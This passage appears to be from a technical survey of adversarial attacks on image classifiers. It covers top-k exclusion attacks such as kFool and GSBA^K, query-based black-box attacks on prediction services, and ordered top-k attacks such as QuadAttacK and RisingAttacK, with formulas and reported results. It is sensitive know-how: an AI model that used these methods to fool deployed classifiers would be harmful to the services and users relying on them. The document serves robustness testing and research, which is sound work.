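| Carlini-Wagner | 76.5% | 15 | 98.1% | 78 |
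| Cross-entropy | 75.4% | 34 | 99.3% | 221 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 75.8% | 72 | 99.2% | 483 |

The basic attack repeats the FGSM step. The improved attack also accumulates gradients over successive steps, randomly transforms the image, and smooths the gradient, all of which help the adversarial images transfer. With these additions, the attacks' top-label success rates are all so close to 100% that they hardly differ, but their mean ranks still differ by a factor of six.

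Ranking attacks by how often they change the top label can favor one that pushes the true class less far down the list. Zhang and colleagues transferred adversarial CIFAR-10 images from ResNet-50 to VGG19. The Carlini-Wagner loss changed the top label on 98.4% of images and gave the true class a mean rank of 5.0 out of ten classes. Relative cross-entropy changed the top label on only 96.1%, but the true class fell further, to a mean rank of 6.8.

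The attacks transferred only partly to Inception v3, whose design differs more from ResNet-50's. The basic attack changed the top label on only 35% to 37% of images, and even relative cross-entropy pushed the true class only to a mean rank of 13. Ordinary image processing also partly reverses the attacks' effect. After Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the white-box images, the true class rose from a mean rank of 1,000 to 201 with relative cross-entropy, and from 390 to 33 with the Carlini-Wagner loss. A mean rank of 33 doesn't show whether the true label returned to the top five on many images.

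### Mean ranks hide the spread

In the transfer results, the mean rank of the true class gives little information about how often an attack pushes that class out of the top five. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the true class had a mean rank of 14.8 on DenseNet-121 and kept first place on 23.5% of the images. The success rate at k = 5 could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 76.5%. It would be lowest if the true class fell to the bottom of the 1,000 classes on a few images and stayed in the top five on nearly all the others. It would be highest if the true class fell to sixth place or lower on every image where it lost first place. For relative cross-entropy, the same calculation gives about 7% to 76%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the means alone cannot show which attack pushes the true class out of the top five more often.

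Plotting the attack success rate against k is a direct way to answer that question. Zhang and colleagues do this for their transferred images, and relative cross-entropy has the higher success rate, especially at large k. Its advantage in mean rank is therefore not due only to a few extreme images. For short lists, the success rate at the relevant k still matters, because the gap can be large at k = 100 but small at k = 5.

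Sometimes the mean rank of the true class is high enough to show that most images lost the true label from the top k. In the white-box test with cross-entropy, the mean rank was 753. The true class ranks no lower than 5 on images that kept it in the top five, and no lower than 1,000 on the others, so at least 75% of the images must have lost it from the top five. By the same reasoning, at least 72% lost it from the top 100. For the Carlini-Wagner loss, at least 39% of the images must have lost the true label from the top five if the mean rank was 391, but only 5% if it was 56.

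*Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) proposes two measures that compare a classifier's ranked list of labels before and after an attack, giving more weight to the top positions. These measures distinguish attacks that have the same effect on accuracy, but they do not show whether a given label is still among the first five, which the user of a top-5 system needs to know.

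### Many top-label attacks do clear the list

Attacks designed for the first label can also succeed against top-k lists. Neither cross-entropy nor relative cross-entropy includes k. Zhang and colleagues use k only to evaluate their white-box attack, not to compute it, yet the attack succeeds at every possible k.

Mopuri and colleagues compared attacks by plotting each one's fooling rate at values of k from 1 to 100 and computing the area under the curve, which is near 1 if the original label leaves the top k at almost every k. The fixed-budget attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10 steps out of 255. PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on the four networks, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.02 on all of them. PGD scored higher because it uses its whole budget to raise the loss, whereas the other two try to keep the perturbation small. Designing for k does not explain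 the gap, since neither PGD nor DeepFool takes k into account, and Mopuri and colleagues even meant their Carlini-Wagner variant to push the original label far down the ranking.

Fixing the budget doesn't guarantee a reliable test either. FGSM scored 0.70 on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, but only 0.19 on the much deeper ResNet-152, where PGD scored 0.71 within the same budget. FGSM's single step was too weak against ResNet-152, so a tester who had tried only FGSM might have wrongly concluded that the network keeps the right label in its top-k list under attack.

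Top-label methods are inadequate in the case of minimum-norm attacks and of reports that give only the success rate at k = 1, but not every method that ignores k is inadequate. If no perturbation within a budget can change a correct first label, none can remove that label from the top k, since removing it would also change the first label. A failed attack does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

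### Recent evaluations still mostly count the first label

Researchers have had measures that cover more than the top label since at least 2019, but large evaluations still omit them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests 36 models against 19 attacks and counts the initially correct images that each attack causes a model to misclassify. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the same definition of success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of how attacks transfer between defended systems, counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the output differs from the correct answer. None of these success rates show whether the correct label was still in second place.

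Reza and colleagues are an exception because they report the success of their black-box attack on ImageNet for a range of k. Their untargeted goal is demanding, since the attack must replace all k of the original top labels with others. Success falls as k grows, and it falls faster when the attacker also chooses the replacement labels. They expect the attack to become ineffective, within its limit on perturbation size, as k approaches half the number of classes.

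Reporting a fixed-budget attack's success at larger k takes almost no extra work. The tester has already run the classifier on the altered images, so they only need to save the rank of the true class for each image and plot the success rate against k. Minimum-norm attacks take more work because the smallest perturbation depends on k, so each value of k needs its own run.

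## Testing whether the true label can be pushed out of the list

The kFool attack by Tursynbek and colleagues extends DeepFool from one decision boundary to k, and stops only when the true label is no longer in the list. With access to a network's weights, an attacker can use kFool to perturb a single image or to build one perturbation that works on most images. An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores needs a different method, such as GSBA$^K$ by Reza and colleagues.

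### How kFool chooses its step

The true label $y$ leaves the top k when k other classes outscore it. For each rival class $i$, let $f_i = z_y - z_i$ be the margin by which the true class leads. kFool repeats four steps:

1. It ranks the classes by logit and takes the k highest-ranked classes other than $y$ as the rivals.
2. It treats the boundary with each rival as flat and computes the distance to it, $d_i = f_i / \|\nabla f_i\|_2$, and the unit normal $n_i = -\nabla f_i / \|\nabla f_i\|_2$, which points along the shortest path to it.
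3. It adds up the k unit normals and moves the image in the direction of the sum.
4. It ranks the classes again at the new point and repeats the procedure if $y$ is still in the top k.

With two rivals, the step is

$$\delta = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\|n_1 + n_2\|_2^2}\,(n_1 + n_2),$$

which shortens both distances by the same amount, namely their average.

In the earlier example with two pixel values, the margins were $f_1 = 1 + x_1$ and $f_2 = 1 - 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and both boundaries were at distance 1. The unit normals are $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, which add up to $(-0.4, -0.8)$. The formula multiplies this sum by 2.5, so the step is $(-1, -2)$. This single step reaches the nearest point where both margins are zero, at a distance of 2.24.

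How much larger the perturbation must be depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two normals. If both boundaries are equally far away, crossing both takes $1/\cos(\theta/2)$ times the perturbation needed to cross one. The angle in the example is about 127 degrees, which gives the factor of 2.24. If the margin $1 + 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ replaces $f_2$, the angle is 53 degrees and the step is $(-1, -0.5)$, 12% longer than the step to a single boundary. If the normals point in opposite directions, they cancel out, and no perturbation can cross both boundaries of a linear model.

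The same geometry suggests that a longer list may not be much harder to attack. Suppose that the gradients of all the logits have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, and that all k rivals trail the true class by the same margin. Any two of the boundary normals are then 60 degrees apart, and the smallest perturbation that crosses all k boundaries is $\sqrt{2k/(k+1)}$ times the smallest that crosses one. This factor is 1.15 for k = 2 and 1.29 for k = 5, and it is always below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. It stays small because lowering the true class's logit narrows every margin at once. In a real network the lower-ranked rivals trail by more, so the required perturbation grows faster with k, but there is no general reason to expect a top-5 list to be five times as robust as a single label.

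### Why the step is a heuristic

For two rivals in a linear model, kFool's step is the smallest that crosses both boundaries when they are equally distant, but not when the distances differ. Suppose the normals are at right angles and the boundaries are at distances 1 and 3. kFool moves 2 units along each normal, which is 1 unit past the nearer boundary and 1 unit short of the farther one. Crossing both boundaries in that direction would take a perturbation of norm 4.24, while the smallest perturbation that crosses both moves 1 unit along one normal and 3 along the other, with a norm of 3.16. kFool can correct its direction after each step, but it doesn't search for a shorter route to the point it finally reaches.

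A poor choice of rivals can increase the perturbation's norm even more. Add a third rival to the two-pixel example, with the margin $f_3 = 1.2 + x_1$. It ranks below the other two, so kFool leaves it out for k = 2 and again moves to $(-1, -2)$. But the first and third margins shrink in the same direction, and a perturbation of $(-1.2, 0)$ brings the third to zero and the first to −0.2. This removes the true label from the top two with a little over half the norm of kFool's step. Picking rivals by distance instead of by logit would not help here, because the third rival is also the farthest away. A good choice depends on whether the normals of the chosen rivals point in similar directions, but ImageNet has about 8.2 trillion possible sets of five rivals, far too many to try one by one.

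The curved decision boundaries of real networks are a further problem. A linear approximation is usually accurate near the image where the attacker computed it, but kFool tends to take longer steps than DeepFool, especially when the boundaries' normals point in different directions. The approximation may therefore be less accurate where a kFool step ends.

kFool still succeeds on ImageNet despite this. The heuristic matters when someone treats the size of kFool's perturbations as a measure of the network's actual robustness.

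### Slower attacks find smaller perturbations

The Carlini-Wagner attack can also remove a label from a list if its penalty term changes. For exclusion, the term has to compare the true logit with the k-th highest of the other logits:

$$\max\left(Z_y(x+\delta) - Z_{[k]}(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $Z_{[k]}$ is the k-th highest logit among the wrong classes. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty reaches zero when k wrong classes have caught up with the true one.

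This small change makes a large difference in the earlier three-class example. There, A fell below both rivals after the logits had moved 3.11 units with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss and 1.80 units with relative cross-entropy. With k = 2, the new penalty compares A with C, raising C and lowering A. Because B started closer to A than C did, A is behind both after 1.56 units.

PGD needs less modification. A tester can keep its loss and check whether the true label is still in the top k, or replace the loss with one that compares the same two logits. But PGD normally uses a fixed perturbation budget, so the size of its perturbations mostly reflects that budget.

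Tursynbek and colleagues compared kFool with top-k versions of both attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, measuring running time, success and the size of the perturbation relative to the image. On ImageNet, kFool took 0.68 seconds against 33.3 for the Carlini-Wagner version, whose perturbations were about half as large. (The text of the paper puts the speed-up at 42 times, but the two running times give about 49.)

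An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. If Carlini-Wagner finds a perturbation half the size of kFool's, then kFool's figure overstated the network's robustness by a factor of at least two. Suppose a buyer requires that no perturbation below 0.5% of the image's norm removes the true label from the top five. A tester who finds an average of 0.6% with kFool might pass a network that fails on most images under the slower Carlini-Wagner attack.

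Speed still matters in large tests. Plotting robustness at ten values of k for 1,000 images requires 10,000 attacks, which take roughly two hours with kFool and almost four days with Carlini-Wagner. A sensible compromise is to run kFool on every image first, then run Carlini-Wagner only on the images where kFool found no successful perturbation below the required size. The other images have already failed the test. For a published estimate of the smallest perturbation, the tester should run both attacks on every image and keep the smaller result for each.

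### One perturbation for many images

kFool computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to any image, including images that did not exist when the attacker computed it. Using it takes no gradients and almost no time.

Tursynbek and colleagues build top-k universal perturbations by starting with a blank pattern $v$ and looping over a set of training images. For each image $x$, the loop checks whether adding $v$ already removes the original label from the top k. If it doesn't, the loop runs kFool on $x + v$ to find an additional change that does, adds that change to $v$, and clips $v$ so that no pixel value changes by more than 10/255. Clipping can undo part of the change, and a change that helps with one image can put the original label back in the top k for another, so the loop goes through the images repeatedly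 until $v$ works on enough of them.

The ordinary universal attack uses the same loop, but it checks only whether the top label has changed and computes the additional step with DeepFool. Tursynbek and colleagues computed the perturbations on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested them on 40,000 others. The table gives the share of test images on which the original label dropped out of the top three.

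| Network | Top-k universal attack | Ordinary universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.5% | 80.3% |

The advantage is about 2,080 of the 40,000 test images on MobileNetV2 and 480 on ResNet-18, so neither is likely to come from the choice of test images alone. But the result of the loop also depends on the order of the training images, and two runs of the same attack could differ by the 1.2 points seen on ResNet-18. Only the MobileNetV2 result is reasonable evidence for building k into the loop.

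The ordinary attack's success is more surprising. DeepFool on its own almost never pushes a label below second place, yet a universal perturbation made of DeepFool steps removes the label from the top three on two thirds or more of the images. The size of the perturbation is again the likely explanation. The loop adds up steps computed for many different images, and the limit of 10/255 allows a pattern roughly ten times as large, relative to the image, as kFool's average perturbation on ImageNet. A pattern that large goes well past the nearest boundary for most images. A universal attack with this limit therefore behaves more like a fixed-budget attack, even though it is built from minimum-norm steps.

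The universal perturbations transferred only weakly between networks. A pattern that works on most images may therefore work on only one network, and an attacker needs that network, or a close copy, to compute the pattern. This makes these perturbations less of a threat to an online service with an unpublished network than to a deployed network that anybody can download.

### Estimating a direction from scores alone

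An attacker without the weights can compute adversarial images on a substitute network, where stronger losses help them transfer, as Zhang and colleagues found. The alternative is to query the target itself. For exclusion from the top k, a natural quantity to raise is

$$L(x) = s_{[k]}(x) - s_y(x),$$

the k-th highest score among the wrong labels minus the true label's score. It is negative while the true label is in the list and becomes positive when the label leaves.

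The attacker can't compute the gradient of $L$ but can estimate it by changing the image slightly and seeing how $L$ responds. Testing one pixel value at a time would take 150,529 queries for a single gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image. Attacks therefore change all the values at once in random patterns $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and average the patterns after weighting each by its effect:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i.$$

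With a few dozen or a few hundred patterns, the estimate is noisy but still points more uphill than downhill. The number of queries replaces computing time as the main constraint, since a service may charge for each query, limit how many can be sent, or detect that they are similar.

### GSBA$^K$ follows the boundary

Reza and colleagues published GSBA$^K$ in 2025 because earlier score-based attacks dealt mainly with the top label of single-label classifiers and often did poorly when the perturbation had to be small. Their attack trains no substitute network. It works in three stages, the last two of which it repeats:

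1. It uses estimated gradients to find a first image on the decision boundary, where the attack just begins to succeed. This image may be quite far from the original.
2. It queries slightly altered versions of the boundary image to estimate the boundary's normal there.
3. It searches along a semicircle for a boundary image closer to the original.

The semicircle lies in the plane containing the original image, the current boundary image and the estimated normal. Its diameter is the line between the two images. Every point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary image is, so any new boundary crossing along it is an improvement.

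A flat boundary shows why searching along a semicircle works well. Suppose the original image is at $(0, 0)$, the boundary is the line $x_1 = 1$, and the attack has reached the boundary at $(1, 1.73)$, a distance of 2 from the image. The circle whose diameter joins these two points crosses the boundary at one other point, $(1, 0)$. This is the boundary point nearest the image, at a distance of 1, because lines from any point on a semicircle to the ends of its diameter meet at a right angle, and the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. If the estimated normal is exact, a single search therefore finds the smallest perturbation. Real boundaries curve and the estimates are noisy, so the attack has to repeat the procedure.

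Boundaries for top-k exclusion also have corners, such as the one at $(-1, -2)$ in the two-pixel example, where the two boundaries meet. Random patterns still work rather well there. For about half of them, rival 1 is the one that still has to catch up, and for the rest it is rival 2, so the average combines both normals equally and points along $(-1, -2)$. kFool gets the same direction by adding the two unit normals. An attacker who sees only scores can therefore find kFool's direction at the corner without computing the two gradients separately, but this takes many queries.

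Whether GSBA$^K$ succeeds on an image depends on k, the number of queries and the permitted perturbation size, so a tester has to report all three. More queries give the attack more chances to move closer to the original image, so an attack that fails with few queries may succeed with more. A tester can learn little about how safe a service is from a success rate without the query budget.

### Long lists need a clear goal

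For large k, Reza and colleagues aim to replace the whole original list, which quickly becomes much harder than removing one true label as k grows. Removing one label from the top five requires five other classes to outscore it. Replacing all five requires each of five new labels to outscore each of the five old ones, which makes 25 comparisons. At k = 100, the two goals require 100 and 10,000 comparisons.

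This goal also explains why they expect difficulty as k approaches half the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and k = 501, only 499 labels lie outside the original list, too few to fill a new one, so no perturbation could succeed. Excluding only the true label avoids this limit for any k below 1,000. A falling success rate for GSBA$^K$ at large k is therefore weak evidence that a long list protects the true label.

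### What a real service reveals

GSBA$^K$ assumes that the classifier returns scores for all classes, but many services return less. *SoK* (2023), a survey of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, divides services into those that return only a label, those that return scores for a few top labels, and those that return every score. It considers the second kind the closest match for most real prediction services. For example, Google's image service uses tens of thousands of labels, and ordinary users would have little use for a score for each one.

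*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) instead calls attacks that see only the predicted label the most realistic threat. For a classifier that returns a list with scores, the survey's view fits better, and testing without giving the attacker those scores would make the system look safer than it is.

A partial list hinders some attackers much more than others. To compute $L$ for exclusion from the top k, the attacker needs only the true label's score and the k-th highest wrong score. As long as the true label is in the top k, a list of k + 1 labels contains both. A service that returns ten scored labels therefore gives an attacker all the information needed to attack its top nine. GSBA$^K$ operates mostly near the boundary, where the true label is around position k or k + 1, so in principle it could work with a partial list there too. Starting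 is harder for an attacker who wants to insert a particular label, because that label may be thousands of places down, where the attacker can't see its score.

*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) deals with cloud services that return only the top k scores, which need not add up to 1. The attack starts from a random input that the service may label "background" and lowers that label's score until it drops out of the returned list. This first stage is an exclusion attack in the sense used here. The attack then picks one of the labels still in the list and raises its score, reducing the step size when necessary to keep that label in the list. Because the attack starts from noise rather than a photograph, it shows that the service can be made to recognise objects in noise, but not that a slight change can hide an object in a real picture.

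*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack that uses only the order of the returned labels, not their scores. The attack tries to raise a target label in the list and measures progress by k minus the label's rank. With k = 5, a label in third place gets a value of 2. Most small changes to an image leave the rank unchanged, so this value alone doesn't show which changes help. The attack therefore adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their values. If the target's ranks in four noisy copies are 3, 3, 2 and 4, the average is 2. If a change to the image moves the target from third place to second in one of the copies, the average rises to 2.25, and the attacker knows that the change helped even though the target's rank in the image without noise is still 3.

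An attacker could also use this measure to push the true label out of the list, by lowering the measure for that label. The returned list contains the true label until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can see its rank for as long as needed. Hiding the scores would increase the number of queries, since each noisy copy requires one, but the attacker would still see the rank that the attack depends on.

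### Query attacks in 2026

Unlike white-box attacks, query attacks leave a trace in the queries they send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that attacks using only the model's output labels can need tens of thousands of queries, all very similar. A stateful defence records past queries and checks for such similarities. GSBA$^K$ also queries many slightly altered versions of the same image whenever it estimates a normal, so a stateful defence could in principle detect it for any value of k.

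Defences designed against score-based attacks still define an attack's success by the top label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful once another label scores higher than the original, and the attack then stops. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) considers attacks that lower the top prediction's confidence relative to that of its strongest competitor. When an attack succeeds against these defences, the tests therefore don't measure how many more queries it would need to push the true label out of the list.

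*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2026) is the closest 2026 relative of GSBA$^K$. It extends CGBA, the attack from which GSBA$^K$ borrowed its semicircular search and which uses only the predicted label. Sun's method estimates from queries how strongly the boundary curves, and uses the estimate to improve on CGBA's performance. Sun also found a statistical connection between boundary curvature and robustness across a wide range of classifiers. Curvature estimates might help a top-k attack in the same way, but the corners where several boundaries meet would be a difficulty, since curvature has no finite value at a corner.

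## Testing whether an attacker can dictate the ranked list

An ordered top-k attack controls which label appears in each of the top k places, whereas an exclusion attack only removes the true label from the list. For example, the attacker might want a network that correctly recognises a redshank, a wading bird, to rank "mask", "analog clock" and "slide rule" first, second and third instead. Between 2020 and 2025, these attacks went from lists of ten labels to lists of thirty, always with full access to the network's weights. The methods below all come from one group at North Carolina State University, which also ran the comparisons between them.

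### The list as a chain of inequalities

Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (2020), pose the problem as a search for the smallest perturbation that puts the logits in the right order. If the attacker wants the labels $a_1, \dots, a_k$, none of them the true one, the logits of the altered image must satisfy

$$z_{a_1} > z_{a_2} > \dots > z_{a_k} > z_j \quad \text{for every class } j \text{ outside the list.}$$

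With $m$ classes, dictating the top $k$ in order requires $k-1$ inequalities between neighbouring targets and $m-k$ between the last target and the remaining classes, or $m-1$ in total. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the total is 999 for any $k$. The problem still gets harder as $k$ grows. An attacker with one target can satisfy all 999 inequalities by raising a single logit far enough, but an attacker with thirty must get all thirty logits above the other 970 while keeping them in the specified order.

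A network's logits depend on the pixels in a complicated, nonlinear way, so an attacker can't solve these inequalities with a standard solver. The methods differ mainly in which problem they solve instead.

### Two losses for an ordered list

Zhang and Wu's baseline extends the Carlini-Wagner loss to k targets:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(0,\; \max_{j \notin \{a_1,\dots,a_i\}} z_j \;-\; \min_{j \in \{a_1,\dots,a_i\}} z_j\right).$$

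Term $i$ is zero once the first $i$ targets all score at least as high as every other class. If every term is zero, the list is in the right order, except for possible ties. With k = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary targeted loss. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019), subtracts only the logit of $a_i$ instead of the lowest logit among the first $i$ targets. Both versions reach zero on the same images, but they can change the logits differently while the order is still wrong, so testers should report which version they used.

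Their own method, adversarial distillation, replaces the inequalities with a complete set of probabilities for the network to imitate. It builds them in three steps:

1. The first target gets a logit of 10, and each later target gets 0.3 less than the one before it.
2. Every other class gets a logit equal to its average similarity to the targets. Zhang and Wu measure similarity with word vectors for the class names, which give a number between −1 and 1 that is higher for related words.
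3. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities.

The attack then minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the network's output and $q$ is the target distribution. The divergence is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are equal. With k = 5 and no word similarities, $q$ assigns 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10% to the five targets, and the other 995 classes share the remaining 1.5%.

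Zhang and Wu tested both losses on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target lists. For each image they tried nine values of the constant that balances the two parts of the objective, with a set number of optimisation steps for each value. These are the success rates for ResNet-50 at k = 10:

| Steps for each of nine constants | Extended Carlini-Wagner | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0.2% |
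| 100 | 11.8% | 51.2% |
| 1,000 | 64.5% | 98.4% |

At k = 5 with 1,000 steps, both losses succeeded on every image, but distillation needed a smaller perturbation, with an average $\ell_2$ norm of 1.35 against 2.16 for the other loss. Distillation's advantage didn't hold on AOGNet-12M, a less common design, where both losses succeeded on more than 99.8% of images at k = 10 with 1,000 steps, and distillation did slightly worse with 100 steps. For lists of twenty or more labels, both losses failed in most cases, even with the largest budget.

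One likely reason distillation has trouble with long lists is that its loss barely penalizes mistakes near the end of the list. If the network's output matches the target distribution exactly, except that two neighbouring targets have swapped places, the divergence is 0.3 times the difference between their probabilities. In a list of twenty, swapping the first two targets therefore produces a divergence about 220 times as large as swapping the last two, even though either swap makes the attack fail.

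### How a lower loss can spoil the order

Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, found a different weakness in both losses. Their example has five classes, the targets [2, 3, 1] and the current ranking [4, 2, 3, 5, 1]. The three targets are already in the right order relative to each other, and only class 4 and class 5 are in the way. The extended Carlini-Wagner loss comes to

$$L = (z_4 - z_2) + (z_4 - z_3) + (z_4 - z_1),$$

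which asks for a lower score for class 4 and higher scores for classes 1, 2 and 3. It contains nothing that would keep class 2 ahead of class 3, or class 3 ahead of class 1. The next step may therefore produce the ranking [1, 3, 2, 4, 5].

Numbers make this easier to see. Let the logits of classes 1 to 5 be 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2, which gives the ranking in the example and a loss of 7. If a step changes them to 5, 4.2, 4.5, 3 and 2, the loss falls to 1.6, but the targets now come in the order 1, 3, 2. (This would count as a success for a target-set attack, since the right three labels fill the top three places.)

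The targets can end up in the wrong order because the attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels. If the attacker could move the logits directly, this loss would raise all three targets at the same rate and preserve their order. But a pixel change that lowers class 4 may raise class 1 by a lot and class 2 by very little. Because class 2 now trails class 1, the loss changes and later steps can restore the order. These corrections use up steps, and a longer list has more neighbours that can swap. This fits the steep rise in success between 100 and 1,000 steps in Zhang and Wu's results.

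According to Paniagua and colleagues, adversarial distillation has a similar problem and also imposes constraints the attacker doesn't need. It prescribes a probability for every class, which sets a target order even for the classes outside the list.

### QuadAttacK solves for features first

QuadAttacK drops the surrogate loss and works with the inequalities themselves. For the targets [2, 3, 1], it collects them in a matrix with one row per inequality and one column per class. With the targets' columns first, so that the classes come in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, the matrix is

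$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $D$ subtracts one logit from another. If $z$ holds the logits in the same order as the columns, the list is right when every entry of $Dz$ is positive. In the example above, $z$ is (4, 3, 1, 5, 2) and $Dz$ is (1, 2, −4, −1), so the first two inequalities already hold and the last two don't.

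The method relies on the fact that the last layer of these networks is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers $h$, its features, and the last layer computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$ with fixed weights $W$ and biases $b$. The inequalities are therefore linear in the features, although they are far from linear in the pixels. Each iteration has two parts:

1. **Find target features.** QuadAttacK looks for the features $\hat h$ closest to the current $h$ that put the list in order with a small margin:
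$$\min_{\hat h} \|\hat h - h\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(W\hat h + b) \geq 0.2.$$
This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that solvers can handle exactly.
2. **Move the pixels.** QuadAttacK takes one gradient step on the perturbation, which reduces a weighted sum of the distance between the image's features and $\hat h$ and the size of the perturbation. It then clips the pixel values to the valid range.

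The image's features usually move only part of the way to $\hat h$, so the next iteration solves a new program from where they end up.

In the five-class example, suppose for simplicity that the features are the logits themselves. The program leaves class 2 at 4 and class 5 at 2. It moves class 3 from 3 to 3.2, class 1 from 1 to 3 and class 4 from 5 to 2.8. The ranking becomes [2, 3, 1, 4, 5], with little change to the classes that were already in the right order. The program protects this order only in the target features, so the gradient step on the pixels can still upset it, but the next program takes any new violation into account.

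Paniagua and colleagues tested QuadAttacK on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, that all four of their networks classified correctly. For each image and each k they drew five random target lists. On ResNet-50 at k = 10, with 60 steps and a single value of the balancing constant, distillation succeeded on 10% of attempts and QuadAttacK on 99.8%. At k = 20 distillation failed every time, and QuadAttacK succeeded on 25% of attempts on ResNet-50, 60% on ViT-B, 75% on DeiT-S and 92% on DenseNet-121. (ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers, a newer type of network than the other two.)

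Distillation's 10% is partly due to the small budget, since it reached 98.4% at k = 10 in Zhang and Wu's tests when it had nine runs of 1,000 steps. QuadAttacK's steps also take longer because each one requires solving a quadratic program. On ResNet-50 it ran 2.5 steps per second, against 32 for distillation, so distillation could take about 780 steps in the time QuadAttacK needs for 60. But even with nine runs of 60 steps, 540 in total, distillation reached only 20%. QuadAttacK therefore does have an advantage at k = 10, though a smaller one than a comparison at equal step counts suggests.

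### Some lists may be impossible

A feature vector that satisfies all the inequalities in the quadratic program may not exist. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features and DenseNet-121 computes 1,024, both more than the 999 inequalities. If the 999 rows of $DW$ are linearly independent, some feature vector can set the gaps between logits to any values, so every ordered list has a solution. ViT-B has only 768 features and DeiT-S only 384, so their rows can't be linearly independent and this argument doesn't guarantee a solution.

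Some networks can't produce certain rankings, however large the perturbation. For example, if three classes have the logits $-h$, $0$ and $h$, where $h$ is the only feature, the second class can never come first on its own, because one of the other two logits is positive whenever $h$ isn't zero.

Ordered lists reach this limit sooner than single targets do. With five classes and two features, each pair of classes has equal logits along a line in the feature plane. The ten lines divide the plane into at most 46 regions, each with its own ranking. There are 60 ordered top-3 lists of five classes, so at least 14 are impossible.

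This count doesn't carry over directly to ImageNet, where a list of twenty leaves the other 980 classes free to fall in any order. That freedom makes a solution much easier to find than if the attacker had to fix the whole ranking. QuadAttacK's 75% success at k = 20 on DeiT-S shows that many such lists are possible even with 384 features. The success rate doesn't show whether the other attempts failed because the list was impossible or because the attack ran out of steps.

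A tester can tell these cases apart with fairly little computation. The inequalities depend on the network and the target list but not on the image, so the tester can solve one linear program per list to check whether any feature vector satisfies them. If none does, the attack's failure is not evidence of how robust the network is to other lists.

Even if suitable features exist, there may be no image that has them. For example, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 never produce negative features, but the quadratic program doesn't include this constraint. Its solution may therefore contain features that no image can have, in which case the pixel step can only move towards them.

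### RisingAttacK works on the pixels directly

Reaching the features closest to the current ones may require a large change to the image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) therefore formulates the program in terms of pixels in its attack, RisingAttacK.

Near the current image $\hat x$, the logits are roughly linear in the pixels:

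$$z(x) \approx z(\hat x) + J\,(x - \hat x).$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of derivatives with one row per logit and one column per pixel value, so for ImageNet it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Using $J$ to approximate the logits makes the inequalities linear, but the optimization problem is still too large to solve at every step, so RisingAttacK shrinks it in two ways.

It first reduces the number of logits. It keeps the k targets and the $5k$ highest-scoring other classes, and replaces the rest with one average weighted towards the highest. This leaves $6k + 1$ logits and $6k$ inequalities, or 180 inequalities for k = 30. The compact form requires all the logits it keeps to stay in descending order, including the classes outside the list. An ordered attack doesn't need those classes to be in order, and distillation was criticized in 2023 for similarly ordering non-target classes.

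The attack then reduces the number of directions it has to search. Multiplying the compact Jacobian by the inequality matrix gives what the paper calls the adversarial Jacobian, a table of how each inequality responds to each pixel value. A singular value decomposition splits this table into at most $6k$ perpendicular patterns in pixel space, the right singular vectors, each with a number that measures how strongly it affects the inequalities. A change perpendicular to all of these patterns has no effect on the linearised inequalities and only makes the perturbation larger, so the smallest step that satisfies those inequalities is a weighted sum of the patterns. For k = 30, the attack has to choose at most 180 coefficients instead of 150,528 pixel changes.

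This result, stated in the paper's title, applies beyond ordered lists. Any attack that takes the smallest $\ell_2$ step under linear inequalities produces a linear combination of their gradients. The singular vectors are a convenient way to describe the same set of combinations.

RisingAttacK also switches the image it measures distance from, which the paper calls the anchor. It starts with the current altered image as the anchor, so it takes the smallest further change that should put the list in order. Once it succeeds, it uses the original image as the anchor to reduce the total perturbation. If it then goes too many iterations without a success, it switches back. It also trims the largest 0.5% of pixel changes in each step, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

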